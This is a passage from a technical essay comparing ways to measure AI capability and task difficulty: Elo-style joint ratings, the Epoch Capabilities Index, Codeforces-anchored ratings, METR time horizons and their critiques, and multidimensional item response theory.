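| LiveCodeBench | Write a program that passes tests | 880 | 20 | 0.045 |
| Waymo | Predict how road users will move | 44,097 | 7 | 0.035 |
| NAVSIM | Plan a car's path | 12,147 | 7 | 0.055 |

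To get the errors in the last column, the researchers sorted each dataset's cases into bins by rating. They then compared each agent's average score in each bin with the score the formula predicts. On ImageNet, the typical gap was just under five percentage points.

They also compared the ratings with ordinary averages by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between agents' ratings and their average scores was at least 0.998 on every dataset. The correlation between cases' ratings and agents' average scores on them ranged from −0.97 to −1.00, so agents scored lower on cases with higher ratings.

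Progress on ImageNet shows what the common scale adds to such averages. AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was rated 1,586, and ConvNeXt-Large, from 2022, was rated 2,035. AlexNet is rated above 64% of the images, and ConvNeXt-Large above about 85%. If the formula holds, the 449-point difference multiplies the odds of classifying any given image correctly by about 13. If AlexNet had an even chance of classifying an image correctly, ConvNeXt-Large would have a 93% chance.

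The paper also offers its method as a way to rate people. One of its 94 agent entries is human, the "human expert" on NAVSIM. It is rated about 2,252, compared with 2,041 for the best AI planner. The human's rating is 21 points below that of the hardest scene, so the formula gives the human an expected score of 0.47 on that scene and the AI planner 0.21. However, the scene's rating is among the least secure in the system.

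But the human entry is the recorded driving that the dataset supplies as its reference, not the result of people taking the test. A driver who got through a scene on a real road is unlikely to have hit anything, so a high score was almost certain. The result shows that a human record can be included in the calculation without special treatment, but it is weak evidence about how human drivers compare with AI planners and no evidence about people on the other five tasks.

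### Which of its results are real tests

The rank correlations are the least informative results in the paper, though they sound the most impressive. Every agent tried every case, and the best-fitting ratings for a complete table always put agents and cases in the same order as their total scores. The correlations would therefore be perfect if the researchers had fitted the whole record at once, whether or not difficulty is one-dimensional. They fall slightly short because Glicko's updates depend on the order of the matches, and because cases with the same average score can have different ratings. With 20 agents that either succeed or fail, the 50,000 ImageNet images can have only 21 different average scores.

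The prediction errors could in principle have been large, but they are a weaker test than they appear, because the researchers calculated them on the same results that had produced the ratings. Suppose a coin toss decided every match, so that no image was harder than any other. By luck, some images would defeat 14 of the 20 agents. Fitting ratings to the whole table would give those images high difficulty ratings and predict that an average agent solves 30% of them. Across thousands of such images, each agent would have solved about 30%, because the evaluator chose images that most agents had failed. The prediction error would therefore be tiny, even though every agent would solve about half of the same images on a second round of tosses.

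Real images do differ in difficulty, so the coin-toss table is an extreme case. The low errors do show that each agent's success falls as case rating rises, at roughly the rate the formula implies. If that rate had been very different for strong and weak agents, the difference would have shown up in the bins. But the bins wouldn't show that an agent is good at one topic and bad at another if both topics are spread evenly over the ratings, because its strengths and weaknesses would average out within each bin.

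MMLU has the largest error, and guessing may be part of the reason. Its questions have four options, so an agent that knows nothing should still get about 25% right, but the formula lets the predicted chance of a correct answer fall towards zero. For the best model on the hardest question, the paper's predicted chance is 16%, worse than a blind guess. Pelánek's raised floor would remove this particular misfit.

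The paper also shows that prediction errors fall and correlations strengthen as more matches are included, and it presents this as support for transitivity, the assumption that results combine into one consistent ranking. But ratings tend to describe a record better when they are calculated from more of it, so this isn't strong support either.

For a stricter check, the researchers could hide a tenth of the matches at random, fit ratings to the rest and predict the hidden results. The images from the coin-toss table would fail, because their ratings can't predict tosses outside the fit. The check would also show how reliable a single case's rating is. Even if all 20 agents were evenly matched with an image, Glicko's formulas would leave the image's rating with a deviation of about 76 points. The agents' ratings come from up to 50,000 matches each and are far more precise.

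### Rating whole benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known method related to the proposal, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It rates benchmarks, which are collections of test questions, instead of single puzzles. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the same kind of circular definition as before: a model is capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark is difficult if capable models can't score highly on it.

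Ho and colleagues, who developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind, give the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. If α_b were the same for every benchmark, this would be the Rasch model with a different unit.

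Elo's system has no equivalent of the slope α_b. The slope is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then lets a model go from answering few of them to answering nearly all, and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and very hard questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4: ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, with a slope of 0.08. A model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML. In Elo's system, 400 points multiply the odds by ten against any opponent. On Epoch's index, the same tenfold increase takes 11 points on ARC-AGI and 29 on WeirdML.

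The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of a complete table. Developers rarely run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. Joint estimation is therefore useful here in a way it couldn't be in *AGI-Elo*. GPT-2 and GPT-4 might both score zero on a research-level mathematics benchmark, and two recent models might both get nearly everything right on an old one, so no single test can distinguish models across the whole range of ability. The index connects the tests through models that were scored on several of them. Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks because they would contribute little to those connections.

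The fitted values minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. As with chess ratings, the results don't determine the scale's zero point. They don't determine its unit either, because the equation includes slopes, and doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope gives the same predictions. The paper sets both by giving one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

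The published index now uses a different fit. Epoch AI estimates a probability distribution for each capability, difficulty and slope, then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also changes scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Every model except the two reference models gets a 90% interval, though these intervals may not cover all of the real uncertainty. By mid-2026, the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

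Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini, one of the first, has a value of about 137, and o3, from April 2025, about 147.

Index values are abstract, but Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts them into expected scores, and plots it against the real scores. A model with an index value of 150, the same as GPT-5's, should score about 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Anyone who doubts the index can look for benchmarks where the real scores don't fit the curve.

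Ho and colleagues also tested their equation on held-out scores, a kind of check that *AGI-Elo* lacks. They repeatedly set aside a tenth of the scores, fitted the equation to the rest and predicted the missing ones. The predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of around ten percentage points. Some of that variation is easy to predict, since old and new models score far apart on almost every benchmark. Even so, a ten-point error on held-out scores is better evidence for a common scale than a five-point error on scores used in the fit.

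In the same check, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted the missing scores as well as the logistic function did. The data support a common scale much more than they support any particular curve relating capability to score.

In another test, the capabilities predicted METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the rest. The two measures agreed closely, with an R² of 0.85.

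Only the average score is public for many tests, so rating whole benchmarks lets Epoch include far more tests than question-level data would. However, if somebody split one benchmark into two similar halves, the fit would give it twice the weight, even though no answers had changed. Rating each question separately would avoid this. Ho and colleagues call it a promising next step, but it needs results for individual questions across many benchmarks.

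### Borrowing difficulty from human contestants

One can also rate an AI model against puzzles that already have ratings based on people's results. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates its contestants with an Elo-like system and rates each problem by how contestants of known strength did on it. The difficulty ratings still come from results alone, but these are the human contestants' results, so adding or removing AI models doesn't change the ratings.

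*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) used this to evaluate a method for getting better answers out of a language model. The model writes 20 candidate programs for a problem, compares them in pairs and ranks them with a Bradley–Terry fit. It then rewrites the better ones using its own criticisms, and after three such rounds it submits the winner. The test set was 73 Codeforces problems rated roughly 2,000 to 3,100, all from contests after August 2025, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

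The problems' ratings are fixed, so the model's rating is the only unknown in the fit. Zhou and colleagues gave it a bell-curve prior centred on 3,100, with a standard deviation of 500. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2,851 (95% interval 2,716 to 2,974) on its unaided attempts and 3,256 (3,049 to 3,655) with the method.

The second rating is much less secure than the first. The first uses 20 attempts per problem, of which 80% succeeded. The second uses one submission per problem, and the method solved 70 of the 73 problems (96%), so the rating's upper limit depends mostly on three failures. The interval comes from recalculating the rating on randomly redrawn lists of 73 problems, the same kind of redrawing that can give error margins for Elo ratings. About one list in twenty would contain none of the three failures. On such a list, the model has only wins, and only the prior keeps its rating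 finite. The interval's upper end, which cuts off the highest 2.5% of the recalculated ratings, almost certainly falls among those lists, so the figure of 3,655 depends mostly on the prior.

The lower end doesn't have this problem, and it is above the upper end for the unaided model, so the claim that the method helps is fairly well supported. The size of the improvement, 405 points, is much less certain because the problems were too easy to show how good the improved system was.

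Codeforces ratings also provide a fuller common scale for people and machines than *AGI-Elo* does, because they are based on thousands of contestants rather than a single recorded driver. A model rated 2,851 succeeds on these problems about as often as the formula predicts for a human contestant with that rating. But the human contestants worked under time pressure in a live contest, and a problem can have a high rating because its solution takes a long time to write out, which hardly slows a language model down. Anyone who borrows the ratings assumes that problems people find harder are also harder for the model, and by the same amount.

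## The view that difficulty needs an outside yardstick

Suppose an evaluator gives a puzzle a rating of 2,100. The rating predicts how often each agent in the pool will solve it, but it doesn't show whether the puzzle would take a person ten minutes or a week, or whether an agent that solves it could do a programmer's job. Someone deciding whether to give an AI system a month of engineering work needs to know such things, and more matches within the same pool won't help.

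Chess players have a feel for what a rating of 2,100 means because they have played opponents near that level. Few people have similar experience with the puzzles in an AI evaluation.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, make the same complaint about item response theory in general. The results don't fix the zero point or the unit of the scale, so the estimated difficulties have no meaning outside the model. They therefore infer difficulty from the results first, then translate it using an anchor, a quantity from outside the results. Other evaluators use the anchor instead of inferred difficulty.

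### Human working time

The best-known anchor is the time a skilled person needs for the task. Kwa, West and colleagues used it to define METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. At the short end, a person picks the shell script out of four file names in about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes eight hours.

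Skilled people made more than 800 attempts at these tasks, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For 21 tasks the researchers had no such time and estimated one. The seven longest research tasks have a fixed length of eight hours.) The researchers then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

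P = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are estimated for the agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The number β determines how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes has odds of success of 4 to 1 on a 12-minute task, 1 to 1 on a one-hour task, 1 to 4 on a five-hour task and 1 to 16 on a 25-hour task. Each fivefold increase in human time divides the odds by four, which is 241 points on the Elo scale, so each doubling makes a task about 104 points harder for this agent.

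METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a one-hour horizon by the time a human expert needs for a task, so the agent may finish much sooner or later. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, so the agent could succeed every time on half of them and never on the rest.

The equation is close to the Rasch model, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty is a measured time, which the agents' results can't change. Kwa and colleagues point out that each agent's horizon therefore doesn't depend on which other agents the evaluator tested, unlike a jointly estimated rating. They also give each agent its own slope, whereas item response theory usually gives one to each task. This leaves fewer numbers to estimate because there are far more tasks than agents.

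The drawback is that all tasks of the same length count as equally hard. Even if every agent easily completes one two-hour task and fails another, both tasks get the same difficulty rating.

In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, doubling about every seven months. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took humans longer, and the logarithm of human time predicted their average success rate with an R² of about 0.8. *AI ‘time horizons’ are mostly not about time*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says METR's graph has a "somewhat meaningful Y axis", which it calls rare among measures of AI progress, but suggests that the trend is really about training data.

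### Hints and demands

The LessWrong comment that proposed rating agents against puzzles also suggested measuring a puzzle's difficulty by the length of the shortest hint that lets a chosen model solve it. The model should be able to follow a chain of logic but not be very clever, so that whatever it can already do counts as obvious.

The commenter took inspiration from Eliezer Yudkowsky's older idea of measuring intelligence in bits by asking how many times a target on a dartboard would have to double in size before it filled the board. Similarly, a hint of n bits picks out one possibility among 2^n, so a solver that guessed hints blindly would find the right one once in 2^n tries. Each extra bit halves that chance, which, when the chance is small, widens the rating gap on the Elo scale by about 120 points. Hint length and rating would therefore at least be the same kind of quantity for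 such a solver.

Hints and working time can give very different measures of difficulty. Adding up ten thousand numbers by hand takes days but requires no hints. People may also fail to solve a problem for years, then solve it after a one-sentence hint. Anyone who thinks of difficulty as the insight a puzzle requires will prefer to measure it by hints.

However, the measure works less well for puzzles with short answers, because the hint could simply be the answer. A multiple-choice question with four options never needs a hint longer than two bits, and a contest problem whose answer is a whole number below 1,000 never needs more than ten. The measure makes more sense for puzzles where the solver has to produce a proof or a program. The commenter also conceded that finding the shortest hint is hard and that one would have to search for a fairly short one. Any hint that works gives an upper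 limit on the difficulty, but someone might later find a shorter one.

Another approach is to grade what a puzzle demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for features of a question, such as the logical reasoning it requires, the specialist knowledge it draws on and how unusual it is. A language model uses a written rubric to assign each question a level on every scale. Anyone can look up what a level means, and a question's level stays the same whoever attempts it. An agent's ability on a scale is the level at which it would succeed about half the time.

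This brings back the graders that the rating proposal was meant to eliminate, though a machine now does the grading. If the rubrics omit something that makes questions hard, the levels won't reflect it, whereas a rating based on results would at least reflect the failures. Comparing the 18 levels with a single rating would also require a rule for combining them.

### Scholl's case against time, and the replies

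Adam Scholl argues in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* that time doesn't measure difficulty. Besides comparing Shannon and Amundsen, he suggests as a sanity check that a good measure of agency in AI systems should describe differences between people, since people are the only decent agents we know. He can't think of a sense in which Isaac Newton or James Watt had an unusually long time horizon.

One commenter objected to the check, arguing that working memory matters a great deal to differences in human intelligence but might hardly matter among aliens with far more of it, because something else would limit them. Similarly, whatever limits people might hardly matter to differences among AI systems. Scholl agreed that human applicability isn't strictly necessary, but replied that humans still provide nearly all the evidence anyone has about agents.

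His other main objection is that METR's tasks have precise instructions and a program to check the result. Many important problems are hard partly because nobody knows in advance what a solution would look like. Developers can also train their models on anything with a checkable outcome, so agents should be unusually good at such tasks. This objection applies equally to ratings based on results alone, because every match also needs a checkable outcome, and adding an anchor does not remove it.

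Scholl originally wrote that the paper's checks mostly concerned whether an agent could find solutions by brute force. A METR researcher who had worked on the paper replied in the comments that this description was too narrow, and Scholl corrected it. He still considered the checks narrow compared with the question of when AI will gain world-transforming abilities.

The most relevant of those checks concerns what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They scored the two sets of longer tasks on 16 features that make real work awkward, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource. Each additional feature lowered the agents' success rate by about eight percentage points, beyond what the length of the task would predict. Yet success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, which is some evidence that the trend isn't confined to tidy tasks. But the tasks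 covered a limited range of messiness. The average task had about three of the features and none had more than eight, while the researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen.

Another reply compared the horizon to scaling laws. Nobody can explain from first principles why a language model's prediction error is related to so many useful skills, but people rely on the relationship. In the same way, human time could be a useful predictor of what agents can do even if it is a poor definition of difficulty. I think this is the best defence of the horizon, and it turns the dispute into an empirical question about which kinds of task human time predicts success in.

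METR (2026) itself reports that horizons depend heavily on the domain. They are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, where people succeeded on about 73% of tasks and typically needed less than two minutes, while the best systems of the time managed little more than 40%. Conversely, AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read. Scholl is therefore right about a single unit for all tasks, because a two-minute task on a screen can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system from a two-minute task in a text editor.

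### Whether inferred difficulty tracks human time

If human time and results measured unrelated things, difficulty ratings based on the results should correlate weakly, if at all, with how long people take. Liu and colleagues tested this by inferring the ratings without using human times, then comparing the two.

The researchers combined results on METR's 170 tasks with results on four other collections: SWE-bench Verified (500 real software bugs), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security puzzles). Many results came from public leaderboards, and the researchers ran the other agents themselves. About half the agent-task pairs had a result. They fitted the two-parameter model, which has the same form as the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but gives a difficulty and a slope, or discrimination, to each task instead of each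 benchmark.

On METR's tasks, the inferred difficulty was roughly linear in the logarithm of human time, with an R² of 0.81. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

This strongly supports the view that results alone can recover something real. The line has only two adjustable numbers, so overfitting can't explain the agreement, and the difficulties came from AI systems that had no access to the human times. But the tasks run from one second to 30 hours, and a measure can do well over such a wide range just by separating short tasks from long ones. If task lengths were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, an R² of 0.81 would still leave a typical error of about a factor of four, so a task predicted to take one hour could easily take 15 minutes or four hours.

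The line also predicts times for tasks that were not used to fit it. Annotators had sorted the tasks in SWE-bench Verified into four time ranges, so Liu and colleagues could compare those ranges with the times predicted from difficulty.

| Annotators' estimate | Number of tasks | Prediction in the right range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
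| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |

Overall, 41.6% of the predictions were in the right range. A simpler formula based on success rates got 38.6% right, and two language models asked to estimate the time from the task description got 36.0% (Gemini 3 Pro) and 6.6% (GPT-5.2). Putting every task in the range from 15 minutes to one hour would have done better than all of these, at 52%. Unlike that rule, the predictions did rise from one range to the next, so inferred difficulty carries some information about human time here, but it isn't accurate enough to put most tasks in the correct range.

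The result was better on Cybench, where the prediction was within a factor of two of the recorded human time for 12 of the 13 usable tasks, and the R² was 0.45. But 13 tasks is a small sample, and Liu and colleagues had left out every task that no agent solved. The recorded time is also for the first solve in a competition, presumably by one of the fastest teams, while METR's times are averages over hired professionals. A conversion that is right for one group shouldn't be quite right for the other, so part of the agreement may be luck.

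The researchers had no human times for MLE-bench, so they judged the predicted times by whether they were plausible. They counted each competition as three tasks: making a valid entry, beating the median entry and winning a medal. The predicted times rose in that order, and most medals were predicted to take between four and 64 hours. But an agent can't win a medal without a valid entry, so medals were bound to have the lower success rate. The predicted times would almost certainly have risen in that order even if difficulty didn't track human time.

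Liu and colleagues used the same line to convert the abilities of successive leading models into time horizons. The 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to the seven months that Kwa and colleagues had found, and reached roughly two hours with Claude Opus 4.5. METR (2026) wasn't sure whether the same model's true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half, but the lower end of its error margin was 1 hour 49 minutes, so the two methods don't contradict each other.

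Liu and colleagues describe the agreement as independent validation, which seems too strong to me. They convert difficulty to hours using METR's tasks and human times, and their list of agents shows that none newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had results on those tasks. The horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 therefore depend on an indirect link to the human times. Both models were tested on SWE-bench, as were six older models that were also tested on METR's tasks. An error anywhere in this chain would shift the newer models' horizons.

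The study does support the claim that growth in ability is visible in the results without timing people on each new benchmark. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post critical of METR's measure, similarly observes that accuracy on HCAST, the largest of METR's three sets of tasks, is enough by itself to predict the steady trend in horizons. The human times are needed to express that trend in hours.

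### The scatter among tasks of equal length

A reanalysis of METR's data on LessWrong, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, asks how much tasks of the same length differ. Its model keeps human time as the anchor but lets each task depart from it:

difficulty = intercept + slope × log t + u

The term u is the part of a task's difficulty that its length doesn't explain. It varies around zero across tasks, and its estimated spread is large. For AI agents, a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as an ordinary task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

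This is closer to the result of Liu and colleagues than it may seem. Under the rough assumption above, their R² of 0.81 implies an error of about a factor of four, compared with 4.7 in the reanalysis. Both results show a clear relationship across seconds, minutes and hours, but a lot of disagreement about individual tasks.

The scatter has little effect on the 50% horizon but a large effect on the 80% horizon. Suppose an agent solves a typical 12-minute task 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that a third of 12-minute tasks are typical, a third are easier by a factor of 20 in the odds, and a third are harder by the same factor. The agent solves the easy ones 99% of the time and the hard ones 17% of the time, so its average over all 12-minute tasks is only 65%. The easy tasks can't raise the average much because the agent already solves most typical tasks, while the hard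 ones can lower it a lot. If the agent solved typical tasks 50% of the time, the two effects would cancel.

An 80% horizon can therefore mean either the task length at which the agent solves a task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, or the shorter length at which it solves 80% of randomly chosen tasks. The post calls these the "typical" and "marginal" horizons and argues that users care about the marginal one. It originally described METR's figures as roughly typical, and so about ten times too long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was around 15 minutes, while the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes.

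Thomas Kwa, first author on METR's paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones, and never calculates an average difficulty for tasks of that length. For the latest model in the data, which he took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared a typical horizon of about 110 minutes, METR's horizon of 42 minutes and a marginal horizon of about five minutes.

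Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed with Kwa because the scatter flattens the agent's curve when a model has no separate term for it. The slope β therefore already reflects the mixture of easy and hard tasks. The post's author accepted that it was a mistake to call METR's figure typical.

The numbers in *BRIDGE* illustrate Barry's point. The METR tasks have an average discrimination of 3.92. On a task with that discrimination, doubling the equivalent human time would divide an agent's odds of success by about 28. With METR's single curve per agent, doubling the time divides the odds by only 1.8 in the example of a one-hour horizon. Some of this difference arises because Liu and colleagues reduced repeated attempts to one success or failure, which makes each task seem to separate agents more sharply than it does. The rest comes from the flattening that Barry describes.

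That leaves a disagreement about the marginal horizon. Barry had built his own Bayesian model, also using the marginal definition. For recent leading models, its 80% horizons were twice as long as METR's, while the reanalysis found them several times shorter. He suspected that the results differed because the human time for some tasks is only an estimate. He had heard that, where both were available, just 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. The reanalysis treats errors in the estimates as differences in difficulty, which makes the scatter look larger and the 80% horizon shorter. Barry used only measured tasks to calculate his horizons.

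His explanation is plausible, and the post's author acknowledged that it would account for the shorter horizons. The author had already warned in the post that it treats human times as exact. Nobody in the exchange had yet fitted a model with all the individual human timings, which is necessary to separate badly timed tasks from tasks that are unexpectedly hard for AI systems. Until someone does, the size of the scatter remains uncertain, though its existence is well established.

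The doubling time hardly depends on any of this. The reanalysis estimates it at 4.3 months on METR's newer data, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, and METR's own estimate from those data is about four months. Changing the definition moves every model's horizon by a similar factor, but it can still postpone a forecast. If growth stays exponential, the reanalysis projects that AI systems will reach an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 under the typical definition and in October 2030 under the marginal one.

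### Whose time it is

Anchoring ratings to human working time gives them a unit that people outside the evaluation can understand, and that separate pools can share even when they have no agent or puzzle in common. But those times come from particular people, hired and paid in a particular way.

Kwa and colleagues compared how quickly two groups fixed some issues from METR's own code repository. The staff who maintained the code were five to 18 times faster than outside contractors. In the example of the agent with a one-hour horizon, where each doubling is worth 104 points, the choice between the two groups would change a task's difficulty by about 240 to 430 points. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The simplest issue for the maintainers required short comments in ten files and took them five minutes.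 A contractor needed 93 minutes, and the agents never completed it in about 30 attempts.

The payment scheme also affected the times. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, so contractors had a reason to give up early on a task that was going badly and start another. METR would pay for up to eight hours on a task, but the contractors' time horizon, calculated in the same way as the agents', was about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low.

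METR also left failed attempts out of the task lengths, partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as boredom. On many of the longer tasks, fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, and the successful ones probably came from the faster people. If so, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, and so are the horizons of agents that can solve them. This makes the long tasks a weak part of METR's scale, and there are also few of them.

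Errors of this kind can change the trend if they are larger for short tasks than for long ones. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an engineer already familiar with the code would take. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try four of the tasks marked as under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. On two tasks marked as one to four hours, the contractors' times agreed with the estimate. The annotators' times therefore make easy tasks look too short and weak models look worse than they are, which exaggerates later progress. With those times, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

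Inferring difficulty from agents' results doesn't avoid these problems if the difficulties are converted into hours using METR's times, as Liu and colleagues do. Timing different people would change the hours assigned to each puzzle, though not the order of the puzzles, which comes from the agents' successes and failures. An evaluator who reports hours should therefore also report who was timed and how well they knew the material.

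## The view that one number is too few

Converting a rating into hours gives it a useful unit, but each agent still has a single ability and each puzzle a single difficulty. Suppose one agent writes proofs easily but struggles to operate a computer through its screen, and another does the reverse. Whatever the unit, no single ranking of proofs and screen tasks by difficulty will be right for both agents. People who hold this view think that agents differ in several ways, and that a single rating hides these differences by averaging over them.

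### What one dimension requires

In the Rasch model, the log-odds that agent i solves puzzle j are θ_i − b_j. For two puzzles P and Q, the difference between an agent's log-odds is

(θ_i − b_P) − (θ_i − b_Q) = b_Q − b_P

The agent's ability cancels out when one puzzle's log-odds are subtracted from another's, so the gap between two puzzles must be the same for every agent. The two-parameter model lets the gap vary with ability. But as long as every puzzle's discrimination is positive, an agent that does better than another on one puzzle must do better on all of them.

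Two specialists are enough to break both conditions.

| | Puzzle P | Puzzle Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | solved 20 of 22 | solved 2 of 22 |
| Agent B | solved 2 of 22 | solved 20 of 22 |

Each agent has 22 successes in 44 attempts, and each puzzle has 22 wins in 44 matches. The likelihood equations depend only on these totals, so all four best-fitting ratings are equal, and the Rasch model predicts a 50% success rate for every pair. The actual rates are 91% and 9%, so the prediction is wrong by 41 percentage points for every pair. Collecting a thousand times as many attempts with the same success rates would not change the ratings.

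These results form a cycle in which A usually beats P, P usually beats B, B usually beats Q, and Q usually beats A. Rock-paper-scissors forms a cycle with only three players, but every match here is between an agent and a puzzle, so the shortest possible cycle has four. Ratings can't reproduce the cycle, because each player's rating would have to be higher than the next one's, which would make A's rating higher than itself.

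### Models with more than one ability

Multidimensional item response theory gives each agent several abilities. With two, the chance that agent i solves puzzle j is

P = σ(a_j1 θ_i1 + a_j2 θ_i2 − d_j)

Here θ_i1 and θ_i2 are the agent's abilities, and d_j is the puzzle's overall difficulty. The discriminations a_j1 and a_j2 measure how strongly success on the puzzle depends on each ability. To fit the example, let P depend only on the first ability and Q only on the second, each with a discrimination of 1 for that ability and a difficulty of 0. If A has abilities of 2.3 and −2.3 and B has the reverse, the formula gives A a 91% chance of solving P and a 9% chance of solving Q, and gives B the reverse.

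Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. This suits a puzzle that can be solved with either skill. For a puzzle that requires both, test theorists can instead multiply two curves, one for each skill, so an agent with a 50% chance at each part has a 25% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, compares the exploratory version of the method to unsupervised learning. The computer receives only the table of successes and failures and finds the dimensions that explain it best. The researcher then works out what those dimensions mean. In the confirmatory version, the researcher decides beforehand which puzzles depend on which ability, then tests that choice against the data.

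The two-ability model is more flexible, but it has to estimate more numbers from the same data. For 20 agents and 1,000 puzzles, which give 20,000 results, the Rasch model estimates about 1,020 numbers and the two-ability model about 3,040, including three for each puzzle. In the example with two agents, the two-ability model fits the four results perfectly, but it would have fitted any other four equally well.

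Even a single discrimination per puzzle is hard to estimate with as few agents as AI evaluators usually have. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, divided a pool of up to 192 language models into random halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in one half and checked those questions' discriminations in the other. On average, the questions kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Priors that shrink extreme estimates raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

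The results also don't determine the axes. Rotating the abilities and discriminations together doesn't change any prediction, so a computer may return "proofs" and "screen tasks" or some mixture of the two. There is also no longer a single ranking, because A is ahead on one ability and B on the other. Anyone who ranks them has to decide how much each ability should count. The rating proposal was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid that kind of judgment.

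### Separating ratings from cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* keeps the ratings and adds a cyclic part that they leave out. It shows that, when all players meet each other, Elo ratings can reproduce the win probabilities only if, for every three players A, B and C, the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A add up to zero. Otherwise, the table of log-odds splits into a rating part, given by each player's average log-odds against the others, and a cyclic remainder, which averages zero for every player.

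For agents and tasks, the paper treats both as players in one larger table. An agent's score on a task is the agent's average skill minus the task's average difficulty, plus a remainder. If one applies the same split to the log-odds in the example, all the averages are zero and the remainder is the whole table: +2.3 for A on P and B on Q, and −2.3 for the other two pairs. One extra number per player reproduces it. Give A the number 1 and B −1, give P 2.3 and Q −2.3, and multiply the agent's number by the puzzle's. In general, the log-odds become

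θ_i − b_j + u_i v_j

This is the two-ability model with the first discrimination fixed at 1. A larger table may need several such products. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds them from largest to smallest, so the evaluator can stop when the next one looks like noise.

The paper's multidimensional Elo does the same for agents that play each other. Its example uses three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat a version with only a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, while the extended ratings gave the right one in all three. Both sets of ratings seem to have been checked on the same games they were fitted to, so the comparison shows that the extra numbers can describe a cycle but is little evidence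 that they would predict new games.

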